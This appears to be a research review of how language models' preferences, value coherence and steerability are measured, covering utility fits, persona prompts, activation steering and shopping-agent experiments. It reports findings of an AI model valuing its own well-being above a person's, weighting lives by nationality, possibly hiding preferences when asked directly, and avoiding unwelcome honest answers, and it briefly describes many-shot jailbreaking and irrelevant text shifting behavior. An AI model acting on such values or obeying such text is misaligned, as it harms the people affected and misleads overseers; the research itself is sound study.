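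If that estimate is right, the trust game may not measure trust. Sending a dollar costs the sender $1 and gives the partner $3. A player who weights both payoffs equally gains ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 from sending it, even if they expect nothing back. Researchers can separate trust from generosity by adding a version in which the partner can't return anything and checking whether the model sends less.

In games, a failure to plan can also look like a preference. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, like the prisoner's dilemma, although it never cooperated again after a partner defected once. It did badly in games where two players want to meet but prefer different places, and would do best by taking turns. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's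 move before choosing. A utility function fitted to the original choices might have made the model look stubborn, when it was only failing to use what it could predict about the other player.

*Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, measured patience by asking models to choose between $1,000 now and another amount after 1 to 60 months. Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,250 in six months, so it values a dollar in six months at 80 cents today. If it discounts exponentially, the dollar's value falls by the same percentage with each month of delay, and a dollar in 60 months is worth 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 cents. If it discounts hyperbolically, a dollar in *n* months is worth 1/(1 + *kn*), where *k* is a constant, and a dollar in 60 months is worth about 29 cents. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices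 tend to.

For risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted this utility function to their twelve models' choices between investment portfolios:

*V* = *m* − β(*s*² + *m*²)

where *m* is the average return in percent, *s* is its standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, which means that they were all risk averse, but the estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. Take a safer portfolio with an average return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one with 12% and 30%. The two are equally attractive at a β of 6/908, or about 0.0066. GPT-4o mini's estimate was 0.004, so it should choose the riskier portfolio about three times in four. Ministral 3 8B's was 0.011, so it should choose the safer one about 60% of the time.

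These estimates depend on the wording. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a more compact format, Ministral's β fell to 0.004. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. The fitted function explained about 89% of the variation in Llama's scores with either wording, so a researcher who used only one wording could not have detected this dependence from the fit. Asking four of the models to reason first also changed the estimates, raising two and lowering two.

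The estimation method seems sound. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama to choose according to a β of 0.0045, they estimated 0.00456 from its new choices. The instability is in the preference a model has without such training.

### Utilities for hundreds of outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues applied the same approach to values in general. They wrote about 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, and allowed only the answers A and B. They asked about each pair in both orders, usually repeating each prompt ten times.

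Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about at that rate. A program therefore picked the most informative pairs, favoring outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. The researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of each outcome *x* varies around a mean μ(*x*) with its own variance σ²(*x*):

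*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*))/√(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it chooses *x* only 69% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether the choices were coherent, and compared the results with each model's score on a general knowledge test:

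- **Cycles.** Choosing at random would produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models the rate was below 1%.
- **Prediction.** The fitted utilities predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately.
- **Gambles.** In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.
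- **Internal state.** A simple linear formula could predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, and it did so better in larger models.
- **Free answers.** The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

*Utility Engineering* concludes that value systems emerge in language models as they grow, and it reports that some of the values are disturbing. For each country, the paper fits a curve *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives, then uses the curves to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

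A large exchange rate can reflect a model's insensitivity to the number of lives as much as a strong preference between nationalities. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a* and their constants differ by *d*, one life in the favored country is worth *e*^(*d*/*a*) lives in the other. With *a* = 1, a rate of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3. If the model hardly responds to the number of lives, so that *a* is 0.1, a difference of 0.23 produces the same rate.

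### Forced choices and a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries arose because the model had to answer A or B. They asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, using the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favored some countries over others, as in the original study. When they used a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison.

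Mazeika and colleagues give a partial answer, arguing that a forced choice can still reveal indifference, which they believe models express by always giving the same letter, whichever option comes first. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. If it were indifferent between nationalities, its answers should not have produced a consistent ranking. They also expected that the model might deny such a preference if asked directly. On this view, a neutral option lets the model give a socially acceptable answer that hides a real tendency.

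However, a consistent tendency can still be weak. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not estimate exchange rates, so their ranking shows that a tendency exists but not that it is as strong as ten to one. They also offered the neutral option only when comparing one life with one life. A stronger test would keep the neutral option and set one Japanese life against five American lives. A model that valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would still choose the Japanese life, while a model with only a slight tendency would save the five Americans.

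Khan and colleagues found that other details of format matter too. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' average answers, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of format for a cultural difference.

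The same study looked for cultural preferences in hiring. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated their preference between the versions. When the models had to write two or three sentences of reasoning before giving a rating, the results changed significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions.

These findings and the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Khan and colleagues asked about options that are nearly equal in value, while Mazeika and colleagues measured utilities across hundreds of varied outcomes. The second group translated their questions into six other languages, changed the wording and labels, and put the questions after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated throughout. But that correlation depends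 mostly on large differences between outcomes. For example, a model should rank an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth below getting a kayak in any language. The order of two similar outcomes could change with every rewording and barely affect the correlation.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the fitted preferences extend to new versions of the same outcomes. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it agrees that the new version is an improvement but still chooses B over it, its preferences form a cycle.

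They started from Mazeika and colleagues' list, in which they counted 510 outcomes, and kept those with a quality that could be made steadily better or worse. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a set of seven versions of each outcome, ordered from worst to best, with the original in the middle. For an outcome about a recession, the worst version might be a deep slump and the best a brief dip. For a set to be kept, GPT-5.5 had to prefer the better version in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven in the right order. Of 146 sets, 100 passed these and one further check.

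Each rung then competed against 30 fixed statements about other events, with 20 trials per pair, half in each order. For every ladder and statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, or 3,000 curves per model. Ajayi and colleagues' main measure is the share of curves that never fall from one rung to the next:

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇

A curve of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% passes. If the fifth value is 45% instead of 65%, the curve fails because it drops from 50% to 45%, even though it still rises from 10% to 90% overall. With 20 trials per value, one different answer can cause a five-point drop.

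| Model | Reasoning | Fully ordered curves | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 80.1% | 58.0% |
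| GLM-4.5 base | Off | 10.1% | 87.4% |

No model came close to 100%. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, which doesn't fit the claim that coherence grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training a small model on a larger one's output (distillation) might make the small model's values more coherent.

Reasoning raised the share of ordered curves by 17 to 33 percentage points in all three GPT-5.4 models. But it had little effect on Opus, and it lowered the share from 79.5% to 70.7% in the assistant version of GLM-4.5.

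A curve fails the strict measure if it dips at any of its six steps, so even a modest rate of dips produces a high failure rate. If each step independently had a 9% chance of a dip, 57% of curves (0.91⁶) would pass, which is about GPT-5.4's score with reasoning. A 14% chance would give 40%, close to its score without reasoning.

Flat curves also count as ordered. A model that never chooses any rung over a particular statement has a win rate of zero at all seven rungs, and its curve passes. That can be coherent if the model strongly prefers the other statement, but the curve then provides no evidence that the model responds to improvements. The last column of the table measures this response as the share of curves on which a statistical test found that the model's choices followed the order of the rungs. Opus had the most ordered curves but the fewest with a significant trend, and its average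 win rates were notably flat. GLM-4.5 base, which had no training as an assistant, responded to the rungs on most curves, but few of its curves were perfectly ordered.

In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning increased the share of ordered curves but reduced the share with a trend. Part of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from models consistently favoring or rejecting an outcome regardless of the rung.

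### Noise, flawed items and stable values

Ajayi and colleagues offer three replies to the possible objection that models do have coherent values and the dips come from noise or badly written rungs. The first is that the models can rank the rungs correctly when they compare them directly. GPT-5.4 chose the better of two rungs from the same ladder 99% of the time, even without reasoning.

That makes a badly ordered ladder unlikely, but a small improvement is easier to notice when the two versions appear side by side. When the model compares one version with an unrelated statement, an odd phrase may affect its choice more than the improvement does. Repeating the question doesn't solve this, because each rung had only one wording and the trials ran at temperature zero, where a model's answers mostly stay the same. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may be unable to distinguish some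 neighboring rungs.

Their second reply is that a rung's position helps predict the models' choices. On 95% of ladders, a regression using rung positions predicted held-out choices significantly better than one using shuffled positions. This rules out random answering, but it also shows that the models' preferences mostly run in the right direction. The best-fitting curve without reversals explained an average of 93% of the variation in win rates. A reader could take the same data as evidence of roughly coherent values with small errors.

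Ajayi and colleagues' third reply is that noise would affect all topics equally, while the dips were more common on some topics than others. Without reasoning, models kept 68% of curves in order on outcomes about life and species, but only 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion. However, noise could also produce this difference, because the same amount of noise causes more reversals where a model is closer to indifference. The evidence is also limited, since the final set had four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion.

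The ranking of models may also favor Opus 4.6, which wrote the ladders and then achieved the highest score. The 3,000 curves per model share 100 ladders and 30 statements, so they provide much less independent evidence than 3,000 unrelated curves would. A fairer test would use several wordings for each rung and count a dip only if it were larger than the difference between two wordings of the same rung.

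*Utility Engineering* has more evidence than a good fit, because Mazeika and colleagues also predicted choices they had left out and found few cycles. Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who argued that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices, but that objection is too strong here. Still, the left-out choices involved the same outcomes in the same format, and a random triple from the list rarely produces a cycle because it tends to mix outcomes of very different value. Neighboring rungs differ only slightly, so the ladders test many more choices between outcomes of similar value. A model can therefore have almost no cycles in one study and frequent dips in the other.

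The claim about scale has some independent support. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models choices between tasks and made them carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models tended to avoid, for example, tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. These preferences concern what a model does next, so they are closer to its behavior than a choice between a kayak and a fall in poverty. The GPT-5.4 results are a weaker test of scale because they compare only three related models.

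Whether fitted values guide behavior is less certain. In open questions, the largest models named the option their utilities ranked highest just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility fit on several sets of outcomes and reported a gap between utilities and behavior.

Even a perfect fit would not show that the values belong to the system rather than to the role it is playing. Mazeika and colleagues also told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians, and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The utilities fitted without an assigned role may therefore describe the model's default character, and a different system prompt could produce different ones.

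## Steerability: how far and how precisely instructions change behavior

Steerability is how far, and how precisely, someone can move a model's behavior in a requested direction. It varies greatly between requests. Telling a model to play a role, such as a politician, can change its fitted values. Bini and colleagues' instruction to think like a rational investor had only a small effect, while Tak and colleagues' instruction to act afraid made a small model refuse nearly every gamble.

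Suppose an investment assistant normally puts 60% of a customer's money into stocks. A customer asks it to be slightly more cautious, hoping for about 50%. Reach is how far any instruction can move the share. Precision is how close the resulting share is to 50%. Side effects are changes the customer didn't ask for, such as a switch to funds with higher fees. If "slightly more cautious" cuts the share to zero, the assistant has a long reach and poor precision.

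### Movement from the unsteered baseline

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how far instructions could shift models on 32 traits and attitudes, such as agreeableness and the belief that the ends justify the means. They gave six small open models a system prompt with one or more principles to follow, such as that it is important to keep organized. They then asked the model, yes or no, whether it would say another statement about the same trait, such as one about taking a haphazard approach to tasks. Some statements expressed the trait and others its opposite, to offset any tendency to say yes.

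Their index compares the steered answers with the answers the model gives without any principles:

γ⁺ = [*W*(*p*, *p*ₘₐₓ) − *W*(*p*⁺, *p*ₘₐₓ)] / *W*(*p*ₘₐₓ, *p*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *p* describes how often the unsteered model expresses the trait, and *p*⁺ describes how often it does after steering upward. *p*ₘₐₓ describes a model that always expresses the trait, and *p*ₘᵢₙ describes one that never does. Each is a probability distribution, because a limited number of answers leaves the true rate uncertain. *W* is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. The index for steering downward replaces *p*ₘₐₓ in the numerator with *p*ₘᵢₙ.

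If each distribution is a single number, *W* is the difference between the two numbers. Suppose the baseline is 0.7. Steering up to 0.9 scores (0.3 − 0.1)/1 = 0.2, out of a possible 0.3. Steering down to 0.4 scores (0.7 − 0.4)/1 = 0.3, out of a possible 0.7. The downward score is higher, even though steering covered 43% of the available distance downward and 67% upward. A negative score means the model moved in the wrong direction.

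Models were usually easier to steer downward. With one principle, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward, and IBM's Granite 7B averaged 0.05 and 0.16. Some of this asymmetry comes from the baselines. Steering can't lower a trait by more than its baseline, so Llama's average baseline must have been at least about 0.56. Its upward score could therefore have been at most about 0.44, and the actual score was at least half of that maximum. The scores alone don't show that Llama resists upward steering more than downward.

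Adding principles generally increased the effect, but in the more advanced models it leveled off after a few. One sentence often produced most of the change, which suits users who want a large change but makes a small one harder to achieve.

The method tests one trait at a time, so it can't detect side effects on the others. It also relies on yes-or-no answers, and a model that has just read a principle about tidiness can infer that it should reject a statement about haphazard work. A few free-text examples suggest the effect is broader. When Miehling and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether it often starts arguments, it answered that it was an AI assistant without personal interactions. After being given a single principle about ignoring other people's needs, it answered that it loved to stir the pot.

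### Personas with unlikely combinations of views

Many users steer a model by giving it a persona. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) used Pew Research Center survey data to build personas that each paired a demographic group with an opinion. They called a persona incongruous if the opinion is less common in the group, as with a political liberal who wants higher military spending. Seven models, now several generations old, wrote statements from each persona's point of view, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion.

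The models supported the assigned opinion 9.7 percentage points less often for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. For political personas, GPT-3.5 supported it in 100% of statements when the persona was congruous and 83.5% when it was incongruous. When models failed, they sometimes wrote the opinion stereotypical of the group instead of the opposite one stated in the prompt, so mentioning the group also affected the opinion they expressed.

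Models trained on human feedback followed personas more reliably, but their statements for a persona were less varied, by up to 58% on one measure. Checking only whether the statements supported the right opinion would miss this loss of variety.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models the original survey questions in multiple-choice form and checked whether each model was easier to steer toward the opinion it had chosen on a topic. It was in 51.5% of cases, hardly more than chance, so a questionnaire is a poor guide to which personas a model can play in free text. This result is consistent with the importance of baselines in Miehling and colleagues' work, because Liu and colleagues scored where a model ended up, not how far it had moved.

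### Landing on a target

These two studies asked models for a direction of change but not a particular amount. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) tested amounts with a rewriting task. The study used fixed formulas to measure a text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, so that every text is a point in a four-dimensional "goal space". A request to make a text much harder to read and slightly longer sets another point as the goal, and the model's rewrite may land near it or far from it.

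Let **z**₀ be the source text, **z*** the goal and **ẑ** the rewrite. The study calculates three quantities:

- Steering error is the distance from the rewrite to the goal, ‖**z*** − **ẑ**‖.
- Miscalibration is the part of that error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested, ‖**z*** − **z**₀‖.
- The side-effect share, which the study calls orthogonality, is the part of the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved, ‖**ẑ** − **z**₀‖.

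Suppose a user wants to raise a text's reading difficulty from 0.4 to 0.8 while keeping its formality at 0.4, but the rewrite has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. The steering error is the distance between the rewrite and the goal, √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36. Difficulty fell 0.2 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The rewrite also added 0.3 of unrequested formality. The text moved √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 in total, which equals the steering error only by coincidence, so the side-effect share is 0.3/0.36 = 0.83. This share is the sine of the angle between the requested movement and the actual one, here 56 degrees.

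Chang and colleagues gave each model 2,048 rewriting requests, with 32 goals for each of 64 texts. In each request, they asked the model to change three attributes of the text and leave the fourth unchanged. The models came from several families, up to GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random rewrites. Its median side-effect share was the lowest in the Llama family, but at 0.718 it still corresponds to a 46-degree angle between the requested and actual changes. Larger models were better calibrated but had only slightly fewer side effects.

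The name "side effect" is slightly misleading for these requests because the figure of 0.718 includes neglected requests as well as unrequested changes. If a user asks for equal increases in difficulty and length, and the model increases only the length, the side-effect share is 0.71, even though the model changed nothing the user wanted to keep.

In tests involving only two attributes, difficulty and formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make a text more formal when asked to make it harder to read, even though the request did not mention formality. Difficult texts are often formal, and the model apparently had trouble separating the two attributes. Its median steering error was 0.404 when a request matched this pattern, such as "harder and more formal", and 0.535 when a request went against it, such as "harder and less formal".

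The researchers then tried to reduce the side effects. More detailed prompts improved calibration, but side effects remained severe even when the prompt told the model to change nothing else. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the goal worked better. With four attempts, the small Llama 3.1 8B had a median side-effect share of 0.673, better than that of any larger model with one attempt. The model can therefore produce good rewrites, but it rarely does. The method takes a lot of computation for small gains, because each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median steering error by at most 0.031. It also requires a formula for the goal, which a user with a vague request doesn't have.

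Finally, they trained Llama 3.1 8B with steering error as the penalty, on requests to change either difficulty or formality. The average steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, well below the 0.210 that the untrained model achieved with its best of 128 attempts. The average side-effect share did not fall, going from 0.147 to 0.160. (These shares are much lower than 0.718 partly because the requests were simpler.)

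The untrained model's share of side effects made it look better than it was, because in 13% of cases it had copied the source text word for word, which changes nothing and so causes no side effects. Its average miscalibration was 0.986, about the same as leaving every text unedited, which would score 1. Training stopped the copying and reduced miscalibration to 0.294. The trained model made much larger changes, with about the same share of side effects. When the researchers penalized only side effects, the share fell to 0.025 but miscalibration rose to 1.463, worse than leaving the texts unedited.

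Training also closed the gap in side effects between requests that fit the usual link between difficulty and formality and requests that oppose it, mainly by making side effects worse on the requests that fit. The average share rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on those requests and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 on the opposing ones.

### What users can reach in practice

Chang and colleagues wrote their requests from a template, so their results leave out the difficulty of putting a wish into words. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, included it. They split a user's disappointment into two parts:

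best possible output − output the user gets = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − output the user gets)

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose the ideal logo for a user's company is worth 10 to them, the best logo the model can draw is worth 9, and the user ends up with one worth 5. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4, so a model that could draw better logos would not help this user much.

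To measure the steerability gap alone, the researchers showed a person an image that a model had generated and asked them to get the same model to reproduce it in five attempts. Since the model had already produced the image, a failure could not be due to lack of ability. The study covered ten image generators from 2022 to 2024 and 554 target images. Other people rated 60% of the attempts as unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in only 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

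Some of that improvement was luck. A program that rewrote the user's first prompt without knowing the target achieved more than half of the users' gain, just by producing more variants. The model was also part of the problem, along with the users' descriptions. In 62% of cases, judges thought the fifth prompt described the target better than it described the image the model had made from it.

Reproducing one specific image is stricter than most users' tasks, since someone who needs an illustration for a talk would accept many different ones. The image generators are also old by now. But Vafa and colleagues found similar results in a smaller study of language models. With image generators, users improved more than twice as much by choosing among suggested images as by writing text prompts, which suggests that the text prompt was part of the difficulty.

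A model that could produce only one output would have a steerability gap of zero, so the two gaps need reporting together. *GenCtrl* (2026) applies control theory to the same problem. It treats a dialogue as a control process and estimates which outputs a user can reach, with probabilistic guarantees on the estimates.

### Changing the internal state

Activation steering changes a model's behavior without changing the prompt. As in Karvonen and Marks's correction of racial gaps, a researcher finds a direction **f** in the model's internal state **h**, a list of thousands of numbers, for example by subtracting the average state on texts without a behavior from the average on texts with it. While the model writes its answer, the researcher replaces **h** with

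**h**′ = **h** + α**f**

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behavior.

Activation steering might allow precise control because α can take any value. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* with SteerEval, a benchmark that states each goal at three levels of detail. For one goal, the model should express autonomy at level 1, do so by describing self-directed choices at level 2, and use the term "self-authored" at level 3. GPT-4.1 mini gave each reply three grades from 0 to 4, for meeting the goal, following the user's original instruction and fluency. The researchers combined the grades with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one grade is low. For example, grades of 4, 4 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 2 and an ordinary average of 3.

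The table shows the combined scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B on goals about personality.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Internal, difference of averages | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Internal, trained direction | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Control weakened at the finest level, mainly with activation steering. A prompt can name the required term, but activation steering uses a direction averaged over many texts, which is better suited to producing a general tendency. Results were broadly similar for sentiment and style, and for two other small models. Raising the steering strength α didn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that stronger steering usually increased the score on the goal up to a point, but then made replies less fluent and less responsive to the user's instruction.

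An average effect in the right direction can also hide many individual failures. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B toward 36 behaviors, using questions with two possible answers. The average effect was positive, but steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions, with a range of 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

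Braun and colleagues traced the failures to the examples used to find the direction. Behaviors were easier to steer when their examples differed from their opposites in more consistent directions. Suppose two examples differ from their opposites by (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). The average difference, (1, 0), is about 11 degrees from each. If the differences are instead (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is still (1, 0), but it is about 63 degrees from each and represents neither well. A researcher can therefore check in advance whether activation steering is likely to work, although the evidence comes from one model released in 2023.

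### Risk attitudes by prompt and by internal steering

Economists want to vary one preference, such as risk aversion, by a known amount and observe the effect. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this in Gemma 2 9B. The model chose between US government bonds and a fund of US stocks. In one version, the researchers prompted it to be 10%, 20%, 30% and so on more risk averse than usual. In the other, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They then increased a feature associated with caution.

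Prompting the model and changing it internally both made it favor bonds, but the shift came in sudden jumps with prompting and smoothly with the internal change. The jumps also occurred in GPT-5.5 and with smaller steps in the wording. The request may be as much the cause as the models, since "10% more risk averse" has no agreed meaning and a person would not know how to follow it either.

A second experiment tested for side effects on behavior. The model chose between two projects with identical risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. Risk aversion gives no reason to choose the smaller project, but the model eventually chose it as the prompts called for stronger risk aversion. With the internal method, it chose the larger project at every strength tested. The prompt had also changed features for unrelated or loosely related financial topics, and the largest of these changes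 was about half the size of the change in the risk feature.

The feature comparison favors the internal method because the researchers measured side effects with the same kind of features that this method adjusts one at a time. Some of the other topics, such as how strongly a stock moves with the market, are also reasonable to consider when thinking about risk. The choice of the worse project is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone labels the features.

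In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) measured how much each method changed risk-taking in Llama 3.3 70B. The model chose between a certain 50 tokens and a 50% chance of winning a prize. A risk-neutral chooser switches to the gamble when the prize exceeds 100 tokens, while a risk-averse one needs a larger prize to switch.

| Intervention | Prize at which the model switches to the gamble |
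|---|---|
| None | About 125 |
| Prompt: "barely risky" | About 125 |
| Prompt: "slightly risky" | 20–25 |
| Prompt: worked examples with reasoning | 97–101, whatever share of the examples chose the gamble |
| Prompt: reason step by step | About 140 |
| Internal: risk features, moderate | About 75 |
| Internal: risk features, stronger | 65–70 |
| Internal: direction fitted to past choices | Targets from about 30 to 200, missed by about 2 on average |

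The word "slightly" led the model to choices that no attitude to risk can explain. A gamble with a prize of 25 tokens pays less than the certain 50 even when it wins, so even a risk-seeker should refuse it. At its extreme, internal steering can also produce absurd choices, even though it preserved the right answer in the two-project experiment. A switching point of 30 likewise requires choosing a gamble that always pays less than the certain 50.

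The last row shows high precision, but the researchers searched for the α that produced each switching point, and a new task may need a new search. Prompts also did better on other tasks. In a bargaining game, changing the share of worked examples that accepted an offer moved the lowest acceptable offer gradually, from about 10 to 40 tokens out of 100. On a test of creative uses for a brick, step-by-step prompting raised scores by 1.52 points on average, while increasing creativity features lowered them by 0.23. Fan and colleagues warn that too much internal steering produces nonsense.

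### Steering altruism

A direction found in one task is more useful if it has the same meaning in others. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. The model gave 46.4% on average with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when told it was generous and 22.1% when told it was selfish. People give about 28%. The selfish prompt lowered giving by 24.3 percentage points, while the generous prompt raised it by only 2.7, perhaps because the model was already close to an equal split and may not give more than half.

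The researchers recorded which internal features differed between the generous and selfish prompts. To test whether these features influenced the choice, they kept the generous prompt but gave one group of features the values they had under the selfish prompt. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. It fell by only 0.6 points when they did the same with a random group of equal size, drawn from the less relevant features.

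They then built a steering direction from the features and applied it, without any persona, to games it did not come from. As the first player in the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered toward generosity and 2.8% when steered toward selfishness.

Zhang and colleagues ran a placebo test to check whether the direction simply makes the model write larger numbers. They applied it to three short numerical puzzles unrelated to sharing, and the answers hardly changed, which is evidence against a general effect on numbers. But each puzzle has one correct answer, so a weak pull toward larger numbers might affect only the games, where many amounts are reasonable. A better placebo would be a task with no single correct answer, such as dividing 100 minutes between two chores.

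The results also leave open whether the direction represents altruism. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer leaves both players with nothing. Steering toward generosity raised the lowest offer the model would accept, but a purely altruistic responder would accept lower offers, because rejection hurts the other player. A preference for equal splits would explain both the higher threshold and the larger gifts.

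### Instructions and irrelevant text

High steerability helps users with legitimate goals, such as a cautious saver, a teacher who wants a simulated pupil to practice with, or an editor who needs a plainer text. It is a fault when irrelevant text changes the model's behavior. For example, a description of a company's culture created racial gaps in hiring decisions, and a random earlier score lowered a grade.

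None of the measures above can separate these two cases, because they test only text that the model is supposed to follow. A researcher could separate them by testing the same phrase in two places. Suppose two models each choose a safe investment in 40% of runs, and in 80% when the user tells them to avoid risk, so both shift by 40 percentage points. The researcher then puts "avoid risk" in an unrelated article about mountain climbing elsewhere in the prompt instead. If one model now chooses the safe investment in 42% of runs and the other in 70%, only the first responds mainly to its user.

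The inserted text must also carry no relevant information. A news report that a company is close to bankruptcy contains no instruction, but it should change a model's advice about the company's shares.

Making a model harder to manipulate may also make it less useful. Miehling and colleagues note that their list of principles resembles many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of forbidden behavior until the model imitates them. A model defended against this attack may also resist a harmless list of principles. They suggest this may be why adding principles sometimes weakened the effect in some models. Developers who test such a defense should therefore measure how well the model still follows ordinary requests.

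## Experiments on AI agents that act

Most of the experiments so far give the model all the relevant information in one prompt and record one answer. An agent has to find information by opening pages and scrolling, and each action affects what it sees next. This allows new kinds of error, such as buying the first product without looking at the second. Researchers can also randomize more features, such as a product's position on a page or the rules of an auction.

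### A shop with altered pages

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, a program that sits between an agent and a website and changes pages before the agent sees them. Researchers can use it to change a price, a rating or a line of text without building a new shopping site.

In the main experiment, the program picks two products of the same kind with similar ratings and prices, and opens each in its own tab. In the control condition, it leaves both pages unchanged. In the other two, it adds a sentence below the title of either the first or the second product, such as "This product is a best seller!" Sentences like this are nudges, which steer a choice without removing any option. The agent sees only the part of a page that would fit on a screen. It writes down its reasoning, then clicks, scrolls or switches tabs. The run ends when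 the agent adds a product to the cart or has taken ten actions.

Fifty pairs, ten sentences and three conditions make 1,500 combinations. Cherep and colleagues ran them on 17 models, then repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after rewriting the prices to be equal too. They used a regression to estimate how many percentage points each feature adds to a product's chance of purchase.

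| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 (n.s.) | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 (n.s.) | 9.7 |
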